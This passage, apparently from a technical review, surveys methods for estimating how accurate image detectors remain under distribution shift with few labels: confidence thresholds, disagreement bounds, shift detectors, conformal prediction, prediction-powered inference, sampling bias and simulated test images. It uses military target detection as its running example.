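*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better method, Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of its old, labelled images right. The tester finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90 percent of those images, say 0.7. If the model exceeds 0.7 on only 65 percent of the new images, its predicted accuracy is 65 percent. On WILDS, ImageNet and several other collections, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

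The new method is an improvement, but a ratio doesn't show how large its remaining error could be. If an older method is wrong by 20 points, the new one might still be wrong by 5 to 10. It also depends on confidence falling when accuracy does, which did not happen under heavy cloud.

Other methods predict accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on the new images. But models trained on the same images may have learned the same shortcut. Two detectors that both associate launchers with snow will agree that a snowy field contains a launcher, even if the field is empty.

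*ODD* (2025) describes a more cautious way to use disagreement. A second classifier learns to match the first on the old data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on the new data. If even this classifier can't disagree much, the first one's accuracy has probably held up. The method is meant to produce a lower limit on accuracy, so the researchers also count how often the predicted accuracy is no higher than the true one. That count matters to military testers because overestimating accuracy by 10 points is usually worse than underestimating it by the same amount.

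Most comparisons of accuracy estimators report only the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy. *ALSA* (2025), for example, uses it to compare estimators on image, text and graph data under several kinds of shift. An estimator that is wrong by 2 points on nine shifts and by 30 on a tenth has a mean absolute error of only 4.8 points. A tester relying on an estimator should therefore check its largest error, especially if it occurred under a large shift.

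*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that these methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become unreliable under shift. It proposes adding evidence from a foundation model. This should help where the foundation model performs better than the tested model under the new conditions, which is more likely for street photographs than for radar images.

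None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift. If half of the objects that look like launchers are now perfect decoys, the images and the estimate stay the same while the detector's precision falls.

### Detecting a shift without measuring the loss

Software can also test whether new images differ from old ones without estimating accuracy. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared several such detectors on aerial images in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one public collection and tested them on another with matching classes. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent, while that of ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, fell from 98.8 to 91.5 percent.

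Detectors that score one image at a time separated old images from new ones only moderately well, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors that compare a batch of images with the old data generally did better as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images, and one was already reliable at 16. But a detector's alarm doesn't show how much accuracy has changed. The same change of collection lowered one model's accuracy by 14 points and the other's by 7, so a tester would still need labels to measure the drop.

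Conformal prediction is meant to guarantee reliability in another way, by having the model give a set of possible labels, such as "T-72 or T-80", that should contain the right one in, say, 90 percent of cases. The developer first takes a sample of labelled images, scores how poorly the true label of each fits the model's output, and finds a cut-off that 90 percent of the scores fall under. For a new image, the set includes every label that scores under the cut-off.

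The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. When they don't, the tester can still use unlabelled new images to calculate an upper bound on the average shortfall in coverage, as Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. The tester can't know how well the true label fits a new image, but the fit must lie between those of the worst-fitting and best-fitting labels. Correia and Louizos say that the bound may be loose when nothing is known about the kind of shift. They use it mainly to reweight the labelled images so that the prediction sets become more reliable.

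### Prediction-powered inference

Even a small number of labels can correct for a model's overconfidence. Prediction-powered inference combines a few labelled images with model predictions on many unlabelled ones. To estimate a detector's accuracy this way, let *Y* be 1 when its answer for an image is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *f*(*X*) be a prediction of *Y*, such as the detector's confidence. With *N* unlabelled images and *n* labelled ones,

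estimated accuracy = (average of *f*(*X*) over the *N* unlabelled images) + (average of *Y* − *f*(*X*) over the *n* labelled images)

Suppose a detector's average confidence is 88 percent on 10,000 unlabelled images and 90 percent on 100 labelled images, of which it gets 65 right. Its accuracy on the labelled images is 25 points below its confidence, so applying the same correction to the unlabelled images gives an estimated accuracy of 88 − 25 = 63 percent. The labelled images alone would have given 65 percent. The corrected estimate is lower because the detector's higher confidence on the labelled images suggests they were slightly easier than the rest.

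If the labelled and unlabelled images are random draws from the same population, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. Better predictions make it more precise, because its variance is

Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

When *N* is large, the second term is close to zero. In the example, 100 labels alone give a margin of about 9.3 points. If confidence accounted for a third of the variation in *Y*, the margin would fall to about 7.6 points, roughly what 150 labels alone would give. If the system is overconfident by the same amount on every image, the correction removes that error. The predictions help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

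If the predictions are poor, plain prediction-powered inference can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ weights the predictions by an amount it estimates from the data. A weight of zero gives the ordinary average of the labels.

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, adapted the method for models that have moved to a new domain. They use the new labels twice, first to improve the predictions and then to correct the estimate. Using the same label for both at once would introduce bias, so they divide the labelled examples into five parts, fit an adjustment to four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The most cautious version gives separate weights to the original prediction and the adjustment. With enough labels, it should do at least as well as PPI++ or the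 labels alone.

One of their tests used Camelyon17, the tumour slides from WILDS. The original model was 96.6 percent accurate on held-out images from its training hospitals, but only 78.7 and 67.3 percent accurate on images from two other hospitals. The researchers pooled nearly 120,000 image patches from those two hospitals and estimated the share that contained tumour. The true share was 50 percent, while the model's average prediction was 33.9 percent.

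With 100 labelled patches, the new method's interval was 78 percent as wide as the interval from labels alone, compared with 87.5 percent for PPI++. The new method would shrink the margin in this case from about 9.8 points to 7.7. The squared error fell by 28 percent, less than the narrower interval would suggest, so the intervals were probably a little too narrow. In the two WILDS tests, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 88 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the method and number of labels. With only 25 labels, the adjustment made the tumour predictions slightly worse.

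The tumour test estimated how common something was rather than how accurate a model was. In the test closest to a military evaluation, Vadlamani and colleagues took a speech recognizer trained on American English and estimated its word error rate on English spoken with a Yoruba accent. The gain was much smaller than in the tumour test. With 100 labelled recordings, one version of the method was as accurate as about 111 labels alone. Predicting where a model will make mistakes may be harder than predicting what is in the data. These methods would probably save a military tester some labels, but perhaps not many.

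### What the labels are a random sample of

These conclusions depend on how the tester chooses which examples to label. Vadlamani and colleagues drew their patches at random from the pool they wanted to describe. That pool came from only 20 slides, and the adjustment included a separate term for each one, so it could fit the peculiarities of those slides. The intervals apply to those patches and would be of little use for a third hospital.

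A tester can draw images at random from an archive of drone images and ask analysts to label them. The result then holds for that archive. But if targets are rare, a random sample contains very few. If one image in a hundred shows a launcher, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 random images show no launchers.

The tester can sample some kinds of image more heavily and weight the results accordingly. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 images. Analysts label 100 of the flagged images and find launchers in 80, which suggests 160 among all 200. They also label 400 of the 9,800 unflagged images and find 2 launchers, which suggests the detector missed 49. Estimated recall is 160/209, or 77 percent. But finding 2 in 400 is consistent with about 13 to 177 missed launchers, so recall could be anywhere from 47 to 92 percent, even if the 160 is exactly right.

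An archive also includes only the opponent's vehicles that the drones happened to fly over, and analysts can confirm only some of those. Other labelled pictures of an opponent's equipment tend to come from parades, trade shows and captured vehicles. They mostly show vehicles that are undamaged or parked in the open, so they aren't a random sample of the vehicles that will be hiding in a war.

Adding more labels doesn't correct the error when the labelled images are easier than the ones the system will face. Suppose a detector gets 90 percent of vehicles right in the open and 50 percent in woodland. If 70 percent of the labelled vehicles are in the open, it will score 78 percent. If 70 percent of the opponent's vehicles are in woodland, the true figure is 62 percent. A hundred thousand labels would produce a very narrow confidence interval around 78 percent. Prediction-powered inference has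 the same problem, because it measures its correction on the easier images and so corrects too little.

If the tester has recorded the terrain, reweighting can repair that example. It can't account for vehicles of a kind that never appear in the sample. In that case the tester can at least report the range of possibilities. If a detector is 80 percent accurate on the kinds of vehicle sampled, and 30 percent of the opponent's vehicles are of kinds that nobody has photographed, its overall accuracy lies between

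0.7 × 80 = 56 percent and 0.7 × 80 + 30 = 86 percent

before allowing for sampling error. The 30 percent would itself be an intelligence estimate. The same calculation works for images that analysts can't identify, which testers may otherwise drop from the score, although they are probably harder than average for the detector too.

### Synthetic test images

A simulator can produce any number of labelled images of any vehicle, even in snow when no photographs of that vehicle in snow exist. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing than for training. They describe work in which generated test images improved estimates of accuracy for small groups in the data, and see a use for simulation in rare or dangerous situations.

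Fokkinga and colleagues compared simulated tests with real ones. They rebuilt the Eindhoven junction in a game engine, matched the light and rain in each recording, and generated 1,000 images per condition. The table gives the average precision of a small and a large version of YOLOv8, a common detector.

| Condition | Real, small | Real, large | Simulated, small | Simulated, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
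| Day, dry | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Rain by day did little harm in either the simulation or the real images. But in the real recordings, darkness alone lowered each detector's score by only 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.11 to 0.15. In the simulation, darkness alone lowered the scores by 0.17 to 0.19, and rain at night lowered them no further. A tester with only the simulated results would have looked for a problem with darkness and missed the one with rain at night.

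The large detector scored 0.59 on a rainy night in simulation and 0.61 in reality. This close match is misleading, because the simulation exaggerated the effect of darkness and left out the effect of rain, and the two errors nearly cancelled. The real figures are also uncertain, since each comes from one short recording.

Differences in labelling can also cause a gap between the two scores. Fokkinga and colleagues ran the detectors on a public set of German street videos and on a digital copy of them. In one crowded scene, the large detector had 3,028 apparent false alarms in the real video and 913 in the copy. Some of the apparent false alarms in the real video were cars that the detector had found correctly but the human annotators had not labelled, because other objects partly hid them. The software that labelled the copy included cars that a person could hardly see, and the detector missed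 far more of those. Even so, the easiest and hardest of the five scenes were the same in both versions.

Simulation is more useful for controlled comparisons. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on simulated aerial views of a city and changed only the weather. A detector trained without weather effects had an F1 score of 0.68 on similar images, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three test sets with mixed weather. Detectors trained on images dominated by one effect scored 0.55 to 0.57 on the first of those sets, even when the effect was falling maple leaves. Their training images also contained low levels of the other effects, which may be why the choice of main effect mattered little.

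This suggests that developers could benefit from including a little of every kind of weather in training. But Ngu and colleagues did not test the detectors on real images, so the experiment can't show how much this would help outside the simulator.

A simulated score measures accuracy on simulated images. Showing that it also holds for real images requires labelled real images from the same conditions, which testers usually lack. Checking the simulator in easy conditions isn't enough, because its error can be larger in harder ones. For the large detector, the simulated score was 0.06 too low on a dry day and 0.20 too low on a dry night. Fokkinga and colleagues looked for a check that needs no labels, such as comparing how confidence changes with distance in real and simulated images. They found differences but couldn't tell from them whether a simulated score was reliable.

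They recommend simulation for stress tests, in which a tester increases blur or darkness until the detector fails, and for finding conditions that should be tested with real images. A tester with money for 200 labelled photographs could use the simulated results to decide which conditions to photograph.

Simulated scores could also serve as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, although none of these studies tried it. For each real image, *f*(*X*) would be the accuracy the simulator gives for the same weather, distance and viewing angle. A small sample of labelled real images would then correct for the simulator's errors. A poor simulator would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, as long as the labelled images were chosen at random.
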